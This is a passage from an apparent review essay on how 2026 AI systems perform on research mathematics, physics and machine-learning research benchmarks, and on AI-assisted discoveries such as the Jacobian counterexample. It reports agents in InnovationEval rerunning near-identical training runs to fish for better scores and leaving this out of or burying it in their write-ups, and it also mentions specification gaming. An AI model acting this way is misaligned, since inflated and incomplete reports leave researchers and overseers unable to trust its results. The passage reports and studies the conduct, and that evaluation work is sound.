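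The missing parts may have been more than details. The referees thought the key fact in problem 8 was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it they had only some ideas for a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed the same pattern in many submissions, which worked through routine steps meticulously but skipped over the hardest ones. A system that does this will often seem to have the right approach, even if the step it skips needs an idea it doesn't have.

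Weak checking made these failures harder to catch. In the system described in *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a proof and another criticises it. On problem 8, the critic accepted the faulty proof. When the team later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review that proof, it recommended minor revisions and identified how much was missing only after seeing the human solution. On problem 10, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted seven versions, all of which a fresh critic rejected. Better checking would have prevented a false claim of success on problem 8 but would not have supplied the proof.

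The team also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, with similar results. Of the 21 solutions that researchers had reviewed, 5 were complete, 2 were promising, 8 made useful partial progress, 4 made little progress, and 2 answered an easier question than the one asked. Judging from the logs, the system often got stuck trying to patch the same gap when it needed a different approach.

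### Were the unsolved problems further from published work?

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, offered another explanation. She told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in either their subject or their proof ideas. The contributors' statements and the referees' comments allow a rough test:

| Problem | Relation to published work | Systems that solved it |
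|---|---|---|
| **1. Computability** | Close: recent papers contain similar arguments | 3 of 4 |
| **2. Möbius bands** | Close: adapts the contributor's published proof | 3 of 4 |
| **3. Weighted sums** | Depends on a link to a known conjecture | 1 of 4 |
| **4. Maps between boxes** | Known techniques in a new setting | 0 of 4 |
| **5. Random heat equation** | Needs estimates that are unusual in its field | 1 of 4 |
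| **6. Lattices** | Little related literature | 2 of 3 |
| **7. Topology** | A newly defined object | 4 of 4 |
| **8. Matroids** | Key step absent from the literature | 0 of 4 |
| **9. Algebraic combinatorics** | Depends on a recent result by one contributor | 3 of 4 |
| **10. Operator algebras** | Close: adapts a published proof about groups | 0 of 4 |

Problem 2 supports Williams best. Richard Schwartz, who had recently solved a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, contributed a variant that his published theorem does not cover. He thought that someone who didn't know his proof might work on the problem for years. Three systems solved it by translating his proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil kept his terminology and the labels in his argument but did not cite him.

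Problems 6, 7 and 10 count against her explanation. The contributors of problem 6 said there was little literature on the conjecture behind it and spent four to five months on their work, yet two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. Problem 7 used an unpublished definition, and all four systems solved it. Problem 10 had a published proof to imitate, but no system solved it. Its contributors had warned that arguments about groups don't carry over automatically to operator algebras. The amount of work needed to adapt a known proof may therefore matter as much as whether one exists.

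The selection process also removed two problems that lay very close to published results, which made any effect of distance harder to see. Ten problems are too few to establish whether distance matters. Suppose that systems had solved four of five problems near the literature and two of five far from it. Even if distance made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would appear about 26% of the time.

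Some of the solved problems are more informative about missing links than the unsolved ones. In problem 3, several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. The contributors' main insight was a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. A published partial result on that conjecture then settles the problem for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

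ProofCouncil passed this problem by proving several other cases, including some that seem to be new. Its main tool was a criterion about colourings that is the same conjecture in slightly different terms, but the system didn't identify it as such. If it had, it could have used web search to find the partial result in the literature, so this was a failure of retrieval.

Problem 5 had the opposite outcome. It asks whether a heat equation with random noise and an abrupt push at zero can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The human solution required a team with varied expertise because it needed estimates from a *stochastic sewing lemma*, which is not a standard tool in that area. ProofCouncil also found the lemma, used it differently and proved a stronger intermediate result. Language models can therefore bring in an unusual tool from another specialty, though not reliably.

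### Later attempts

A later UCLA system called Ansatz was also tried on the same ten problems. It keeps a growing record of accepted results, failed approaches and open questions for its agents to consult. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report full solutions to nine problems, including 4, 8 and 10, and a partial solution to problem 3.

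If the solution to problem 4 is right, a longer and better organised search could find the idea that the first four systems missed. More computation alone was probably not enough, because ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 had already cost $951, more than its attempt at any other problem. When Jiang and colleagues removed any one of four parts of Ansatz, such as its record of approaches or its separate verifier, it no longer solved problem 4.

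But a language model graded these solutions, not experts. In one version of the system, the agents reviewed their own work and rejected only 3 of 831 intermediate results. A fresh model then rejected 20 of the 206 accepted results it re-examined. First Proof had also published the human solutions in June, so later attempts are no longer protected against contamination.

The third First Proof round, in October 2026, gives cleaner evidence about newer models because its ten problems were new. Their human proofs ran up to 12 pages, and a wrong answer could now lose points. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, rebuilt around GPT-6 Astra, had solved nine problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra by itself had solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cautions against pooling the two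 rounds into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

The third round also suggests that results depend heavily on method. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as a base model of three systems, which solved four, seven and nine problems. The harnesses also called other models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but missing knowledge in Astra's weights can't easily explain why one harness did worse than Astra alone. It also can't easily explain ProofCouncil's only failure, on a problem about geodesic boundaries that Astra solved without a harness.

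### Calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *TheoPhysEval* with 50 unpublished physics problems. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques and would take a world expert about a day or less. One asks for the Page time of a particular black string, a time scale from the theory of how black holes release information. A solver has to find a paper that treats the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care near points where the equations break down.

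Each agent tried the whole set once with web search and once without:

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 49 | 46 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 46 | 46 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 34 | 31 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 27 | 25 |
| **GLM 5.3** | 21 | 26 |

Astra's runs with web search cost under $3 per problem on average. The physicists at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in their own solutions. The one problem that no agent solved gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and involves some wordplay.

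Removing web search made little difference to the results, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. In one case, search led to an error when Opus used the starting data from a paper it had found instead of the data in the question. It did not make this mistake offline.

The weaker agents sometimes had a needed idea but misused it. On the black-string problem, Gemini and GLM found the right formulas but applied the five-dimensional versions to the four-dimensional question. Astra rarely made such mistakes, so known techniques that need careful adaptation are no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. The test provides less evidence about unfamiliar techniques, because many contributors adapted their problems from their own recent papers, so both the ideas and the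 method were often already published. Some contributors had also used AI tools while solving the problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Most of the failures of 2025 were therefore not lasting limits. We can't tell from the scores whether the newer models had gained ideas or methods, because their training data, later training and running time all changed together.

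### What a well-defined question gives away

All these tests begin after somebody has chosen a question and stated it precisely. The founding paper, *First Proof*, describes the work that remains as the final and most well-specified stage of mathematical research. Chandra and colleagues make the same point about physics, where researchers build a theory and choose a question within it before turning that question into a calculation.

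Problem 7 of the second round shows how much of the work can be done in posing the question. The contributor said that the novelty lay in the definition of the object, and that its properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. His team found the answer within a few hours. All four AI systems solved the problem, but people had already invented the concept. Other problems stated the result and asked for a proof. Every system could also assume that a fairly short solution existed, whereas a researcher facing an open question doesn't know whether one does.

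The evidence about the earlier stages is mostly anecdotal. Chandra and colleagues find that agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists would find uninteresting, and that agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They say they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Nikhil Srivastava, a First Proof organiser, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good. It is hard to say whether that is a poor rate without knowing how many of a mathematician's own passing questions are good.

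Published accounts of AI results also raise fewer new questions than human papers do. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, used text classifiers to compare AI accounts of 11 mathematical problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on settling the problem and connecting fields, while the human papers put more on explaining methods, stating limits and, by about 1.1 standard deviations, raising further questions. The study measures how people and AI systems present research, not how they think, so the differences may partly reflect how companies announce results.

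### Measuring distance from the literature

A proper test of Williams's explanation would measure each problem's distance from earlier work and check whether that distance predicts failure. Ding's study does part of this by gathering the literature on each problem and comparing texts. But it includes only problems that AI had solved or advanced, so it can't relate distance to failure.

A useful measure would separate missing ideas from missing combinations. Suppose that experts break a human solution into *k* ingredients and search everything published before the test. Two distances follow:

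ingredient distance = ingredients not found ÷ *k*

combination distance = pairs of ingredients that no earlier work had joined ÷ [*k*(*k* − 1)/2].

A solution with five known ingredients has ten pairs of ingredients. If earlier papers had combined seven of those pairs, the solution has an ingredient distance of 0 and a combination distance of 0.3. The human solution to problem 3 would probably also have an ingredient distance of 0 and a combination distance above 0, because its main step linked a question to a conjecture that was already well known.

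The researcher would then fit a model of the probability *P* that a system solves a problem, such as

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ingredient distance + *b*₂ × combination distance + *b*₃ × human working time.

A strongly negative *b*₁ would suggest that systems fail for lack of ideas, and a strongly negative *b*₂ would suggest that they fail to combine ideas they could have found. The model should include working time because problems far from the literature may be harder for everyone. The two-by-two hint test could then check the result by directly supplying the missing idea or the method of combining ideas.

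Experts who don't know the test results would have to judge how far each solution is from the literature, because software that compares wording would miss disguised matches such as ProofCouncil's colouring criterion. The fairest choice is to use the human solution for every problem, even though this will overstate the distance when the AI finds a shorter route. Using the AI's own solutions would make the problems it solved look closer to the literature than the ones it didn't, for which only the human solution is known.

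The measure would also need many failures as well as successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. That sample is large enough, but most of the failures have no known solution to break into ingredients. First Proof has a human solution for every problem, but it has only ten problems per round, and once it publishes the solutions, newer models may have been trained on them.

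## Tests on machine-learning research

In First Proof, people choose the question and a correct proof settles it. Machine-learning researchers usually have to decide for themselves which hypotheses to test and how much evidence is enough. An AI agent can attempt the whole job because the experiments are programs it can write and run.

The experiments give feedback, but they cost money. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that need 5,815 to 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a common AI chip. At $2 an hour, a run would cost about $12,000 to $42,000.

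Choosing ideas well matters more when each test takes longer. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a project in which about 5,000 AI-generated ideas led to 21 genuine innovations, or 0.4%. Suppose an agent has 3,000 hours of chip time and picks ideas at random from such a pool. If each test takes 10 hours, it can try 300 ideas and has about a 72% chance of finding at least one that works. If each test takes 100 hours, it can try only 30, and the chance falls to 12%. To have an even chance with 30 tests, it would need to pick working ideas more than five times as often as it would at random.

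AI companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so a model can't learn them from pretraining or find them in the literature. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's 81-page technical document on its models never mentions this. Researchers also seldom write down which methods keep working at scale. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and people mostly learn which small-scale results to trust by paying for large experiments.

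In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers predicted that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Recent tests support their prediction about engineering. The tests also suggest that agents often start with reasonable ideas but handle them badly.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match a recent human invention it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which used a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

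Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score per attempt, which doesn't show which part of a long answer was wrong. When a program fails, it often also produces an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which turns such messages into a detailed training signal without a separate teacher. The model processes its failed attempt again with the feedback in its prompt. Training then moves its original predictions, token by token, towards the ones it makes with the feedback.

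SDPO combines familiar ideas. Researchers had long trained models to imitate other models' predictions, and coding agents already used error messages to repair programs. An agent trying to improve on older methods would lack SDPO, but could in principle build it from ideas it already has.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of time on an AI chip) and no internet access. Each agent had to invent a training method, implement it, test it against a strong existing method and write up the results. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

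(agent's result − existing method's result) ÷ (SDPO's result − existing method's result).

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement. But it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15% after comparing results at similar training times and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part of its method from earlier methods. In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) put Fable 5 at 2%, so its method effectively did not work.

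Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Random variation alone makes this effective. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. A score that an agent can inflate this way is a much weaker check than a proof assistant.

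While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI tested two of them and also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| **Claude Fable 5** | None | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Probably in training data | Best score, from a partial version of SDPO, but below the original |
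| **Claude Fable 5.1** | Probably in training data | Tried SDPO, then dropped it after several bad results |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Paper supplied | Below the original |

This is a rough test of whether supplying a missing idea helps. The newer models did better than the two that had never seen SDPO, and Astra's method clearly drew on it, since the agent searched the starting code for the name. But the newer models were also stronger, and Astra might have beaten Sol through better programming or choice of experiments even if neither had known about SDPO. The difference between them therefore can't measure how much SDPO helped.

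Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is fairer because the model is the same. It still fell short with the paper, so it lacked more than the idea. Owen and Bye conclude, as the ResearchGym study did, that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck. But like the papers that Liu and colleagues checked, the SDPO paper may omit some of the settings and tricks that its method needs.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025), agents struggled to reimplement known improvements to the training of a small language model, even with detailed hints. The models used as agents are now well out of date.

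InnovationEval sets a high standard because it compares agents with SDPO, a successful method that its inventors chose to publish. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to find anything as good. The result shows that these agents did not match a good paper, but not how they compare with an average month of human work.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent one central question from each of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded its answers as if reviewing them for a leading conference, rather than using a fixed score. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data.

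The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a program called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for GPUs and full web access. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made predictions on this point had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona paper scored higher for originality (3 out of 4) than for quality (2) or clarity (1). Both sets of authors found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

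The agent went wrong when it tested possible methods. On the persona question, it planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because a quick test looked promising. On the detector question, it considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, using small experiments on data with artificial changes. With more than a hundred hours left, it stopped searching and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

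The agent had access to AI reviewers, but criticism alone did not help. Its own reviewing program never accepted a draft. The reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, mixed with minor complaints. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. A reviewer that rejects everything would also have accepted none of the drafts, so the reviews are only weak evidence that AI systems can recognise good research.

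More effort was evidently not enough to make the research succeed. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, which could suggest that the agent gave up early, but an extra 24 hours did not make either paper succeed. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex program, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money left. Sol spent the whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test a promising one properly. It improved on Opus by finding a real dataset, but still made no new contribution.

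Two questions are a small sample. The graders had already answered the questions their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The co-authors also disagree about the cause, and their suggestions include poor creativity, short-sightedness and getting locked into an early belief. Because the agent had to submit a paper, it could not just report no progress, which may have pushed it towards a negative result.

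Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by agents to disguise bad results, but Owen and Bye found such attempts by both agents they tested. This may be because the InnovationEval agents were trying to raise a score, while the others had to persuade a reader.

### Newer agents on broader work

The models in these studies date from the middle of 2026, and the results can go out of date within months because capabilities are improving quickly. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

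Three tests from November and December include a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference gives an agent little reason to try again, so poor judgement could itself cause a lack of persistence.

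FrontierML, from the start-up Synthetic Sciences, tests agents on 25 open problems in machine learning. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), the agents had 12 hours, H100 chips and collections of papers and datasets. The agents did not know how the final result would be scored, so they had to design their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. None of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any problem. Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523 on a normalised scale, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

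Access to papers makes it less likely that a lack of published ideas explains those scores, but doesn't rule it out. One challenge is to pretrain a language model without backpropagation. Human researchers have no replacement for backpropagation that works comparably well, so an agent that fails this challenge may need an idea that nobody has had.

Routine laboratory work is also still hard for language models. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports on Mini-Frontier-Lab, a set of 29 tasks that cover the development of a language model from pretraining to release. The best-performing model, Fable 5.2, met the human-expert standard on 3.4% of its attempts. Many of these tasks, such as serving a finished assistant, have well-known methods, so a lack of new ideas can't be the main reason models fail at them.

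### Do breakthroughs use up ideas?

Agents that learn from the machine-learning literature also depend on how varied it is. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. It took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally researchers' attention was spread over them with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few account for almost everything. The coefficient had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017.

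Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas appeared and died out, counting each noun as an idea. A noun was active in a year if it appeared in at least ten papers that year and the next, and dead after three years without being active. The share of new ideas jumped and then declined after both AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and the Transformer. The number of active ideas also reached a new high after each breakthrough and then fell, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. They argue that a more successful breakthrough attracts more of the field and leaves less variety to recombine into the next one.

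Nouns are a crude stand-in for ideas, because researchers can develop many methods under one name, or drop a word and keep the idea. The method may also undercount recent ideas, since the data end in December 2025 and a noun needs papers in the following year to count as active. Lu and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. Even if attention has narrowed, the study can't show that this will delay the next breakthrough.

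An idea that researchers stopped using in 1998 may still be in a language model's training data, so the model could revive it, much as people revived neural networks after decades of relative neglect. But the old papers contain no results from modern hardware, so an agent would have to pay for new experiments to learn how well the idea works there. Models also tend to propose similar combinations repeatedly, as Artiles and colleagues measured, which would make a revival less likely.

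Judgement may also be getting harder to learn from the field's reviews. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' average confidence in their assessments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025, so a model trained to imitate recent reviews would learn from people less sure of their verdicts.

### The case for small improvements

Perhaps machine learning doesn't need many breakthroughs. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up, but each record reduced the time by only about 4.4% on average:

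45 × 0.956⁷⁷ ≈ 1.4 minutes.

An agent that can only find small, known improvements could therefore still make a lot of progress if it finds enough of them and they don't cancel each other out. AI agents had set four of the records by April 2026.

Agents have done better on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best human result was 2,990 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. The company's later *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each using eight H200 chips. This table shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, where fewer steps are better:

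| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| **Kimi K3** | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 was the best of the 18 models here but achieved almost nothing in InnovationEval. It kept finding improvements for more than a week when every run returned a clear score and few changes were permitted. This is good evidence that agents don't lack persistence in general.

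Many of the gains that agents find are minor. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, said that his automated research agents found real improvements, but not yet novel research. The improvements included adjusted constants and even a changed random seed, and he found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest in image recognition, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly just shortened an existing training schedule, while the newer model Fable went beyond tuning and made deeper changes to a stronger solution.

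Some of the human records in the speedrun were large steps, so it doesn't show that small steps are sufficient. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers have since used in much bigger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Later contributors who tuned Muon were building on that large step. The contest also has a fixed goal, and its experiments take little compute. A trick that saves seconds on a small model may be useless on a large one.

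### Ideas, judgement or persistence?

Poor judgement explains more of these failures than missing ideas do. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had sensible hypotheses but dropped them on weak evidence. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, a method that works, after a few bad results, apparently because it could not tell a bad idea from a faulty implementation. An experienced researcher would try to find out which it was before moving on.

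*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) reports a similar result in biology. Agents received the records of real laboratory projects and had to choose the next experiment. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but the hints also made part of the choice for them, apparently the part they couldn't make on their own.

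Missing ideas are harder to rule out in machine learning than in this example, because outsiders can't list the methods that companies keep secret. An agent might look unimaginative when it just lacks a trick that every engineer at a leading company knows. Researchers inside a company could check for this by giving one agent the internal notes and an identical agent only public papers.

Judgement would need a different test. An expert could watch one agent work and answer only questions about whether a negative result is strong enough to justify dropping an idea. A second agent would get only a message telling it to continue. If the expert's answers led to much better papers and the message did not, the agents' main weakness would be deciding when to drop an idea.

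## Discoveries made with AI

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's work with a known solution. In 2026, AI systems also solved open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. For each of five successes, the table shows the ingredients, who worked out how to combine them, and what confirmed the result.

| Result (2026) | Main ingredients | Source of the method | Checker |
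|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit distance conjecture disproved (May)** | Towers of number fields | An OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians |
| **Jacobian conjecture disproved (July)** | Polynomial algebra | Levent Alpöge and Claude; exact route unclear | A short calculation |
| **Elliptic curves of rank 30 to 32 (August to November)** | A surface found in 2006 | Noam Elkies | A routine calculation |
| **Riemann hypothesis proved (November)** | Fifty years of number theory | Alpöge, then increasingly Claude | Lean, a proof assistant |
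| **Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved (December)** | Existing tools for telling spaces apart | Partly a human research programme | Lean, for one of two routes |

### Points one unit apart

Suppose you want to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, most points have four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of one-fifth of a unit, most points have 12, because 3² + 4² = 5², so moving three steps in one direction and four at right angles to it also covers exactly one unit. In 1946 Paul Erdős used ever finer grids to show that the number of neighbours can grow without limit, though very slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and specifically that the number of pairs never exceeds *n*^(1 + *e*), where *e* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

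An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points for which *e* stays above a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. It treats each point as a complex number *a* + *bi*, so that moving one unit means adding a number of size 1, such as (3 + 4*i*)/5. The task is then to find many numbers of size 1 that share a denominator. Erdős's grids stay within one number system and use larger and larger denominators. The model kept the denominator fixed and used larger and larger number systems, known as *number fields*:

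1. Choose a number field in which a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into *f* pairs of factors. Larger fields have a larger *f*.
2. Combine the factors. With *k* + 1 choices for each pair, there are (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations.
3. Sort the combinations into classes. These fields have relatively few classes, so at least one class contains a great many combinations.
4. Compare the combinations within that class. Each comparison gives a number of size 1, and all these numbers share a denominator.
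5. Plot the numbers with that denominator that lie in a bounded region. Adding a number from step 4 usually leads from one plotted point to another.

The number of points, *n*, and the number of neighbours per point both grow exponentially with *f*. Suppose, for illustration, that raising *f* by one multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and doubles the number of neighbours each point has. Then *n* = 1,000^*f*, and each point has 2^*f* neighbours, or about *n*^0.1. The exponent *e* would stay at 0.1 however large *n* became. In Alon and colleagues' version, *e* is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value disproves the conjecture.

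Most of the ingredients were decades old. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that some infinite towers of number fields stay manageable as they grow, and other mathematicians had used such towers to design error-correcting codes. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had sorted factors into classes in a similar way, although they needed only one number from this step and the model's argument needed many. According to Alon and colleagues, one new element was letting the number fields grow without limit in this kind of problem.

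The method of combining these ideas came from the model. In its reasoning, it wrote that the best arrangements might need enormously complex algebraic numbers, and suggested that this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". It produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof.

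The result shows that a model can connect distant fields without a hint, which the models that missed speculative execution did not do. But the model could have made more use of the literature. The original proof carefully controls how many primes split in each field, but a published theorem already allowed infinitely many to split. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough.

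People may have missed the construction partly because they weren't looking for it. Alon and colleagues say perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, was a little less surprised when he learned the result was a disproof, and even less so when he saw the construction. Daniel Litt was more impressed. Quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), he called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself.

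### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian* measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the Jacobian is never zero, points that are close enough together always land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that under such a map distant points also land in different places, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

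Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* takes its title from the social media post that announced the counterexample. Several people had claimed to prove the conjecture, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but each proof contained a subtle error. It is easy to write down a map that merges points, or a polynomial map with a nonzero constant Jacobian, but before the counterexample nobody had found a polynomial map with both properties.

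Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found one with the model Claude Fable. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can do the algebra can check this without trusting the model or understanding how it found the formula.

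In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) explains why a blind search would almost certainly have failed. The Jacobian of a typical map of this kind has up to 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero in a counterexample. The map consists of three polynomials with 120 coefficients each, so a search could adjust only 360 coefficients to meet all these conditions.

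On his blog, What's new, Tao then rebuilt the example from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product can hide which factors produced it:

(*t* − 1)(*t*² − 5*t* + 6) = (*t* − 2)(*t*² − 4*t* + 3) = (*t* − 3)(*t*² − 3*t* + 2).

All three products equal (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), so multiplication sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. But changing one of these pairs slightly changes the product, because the root of the linear factor stays well away from the other two roots. Distant pairs can therefore have the same product while nearby pairs cannot, as a counterexample requires.

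The difficulty is that these pairs of factors do not form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao restricts the pairs with two conditions and shows that, for a particular choice, a polynomial change of variables turns the remaining set into ordinary three-dimensional space. He calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Mathematicians already had the ingredients in Tao's account, which are old and mostly elementary. They were missing the idea of using multiplication this way and the discovery that one slice has the right shape. But people worked out this explanation after seeing the formula, and the model may have reached the formula by another route. The case is good evidence that Alpöge and Claude had something better than brute force, but it only weakly indicates what that was. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

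### Elliptic curves and an old technique

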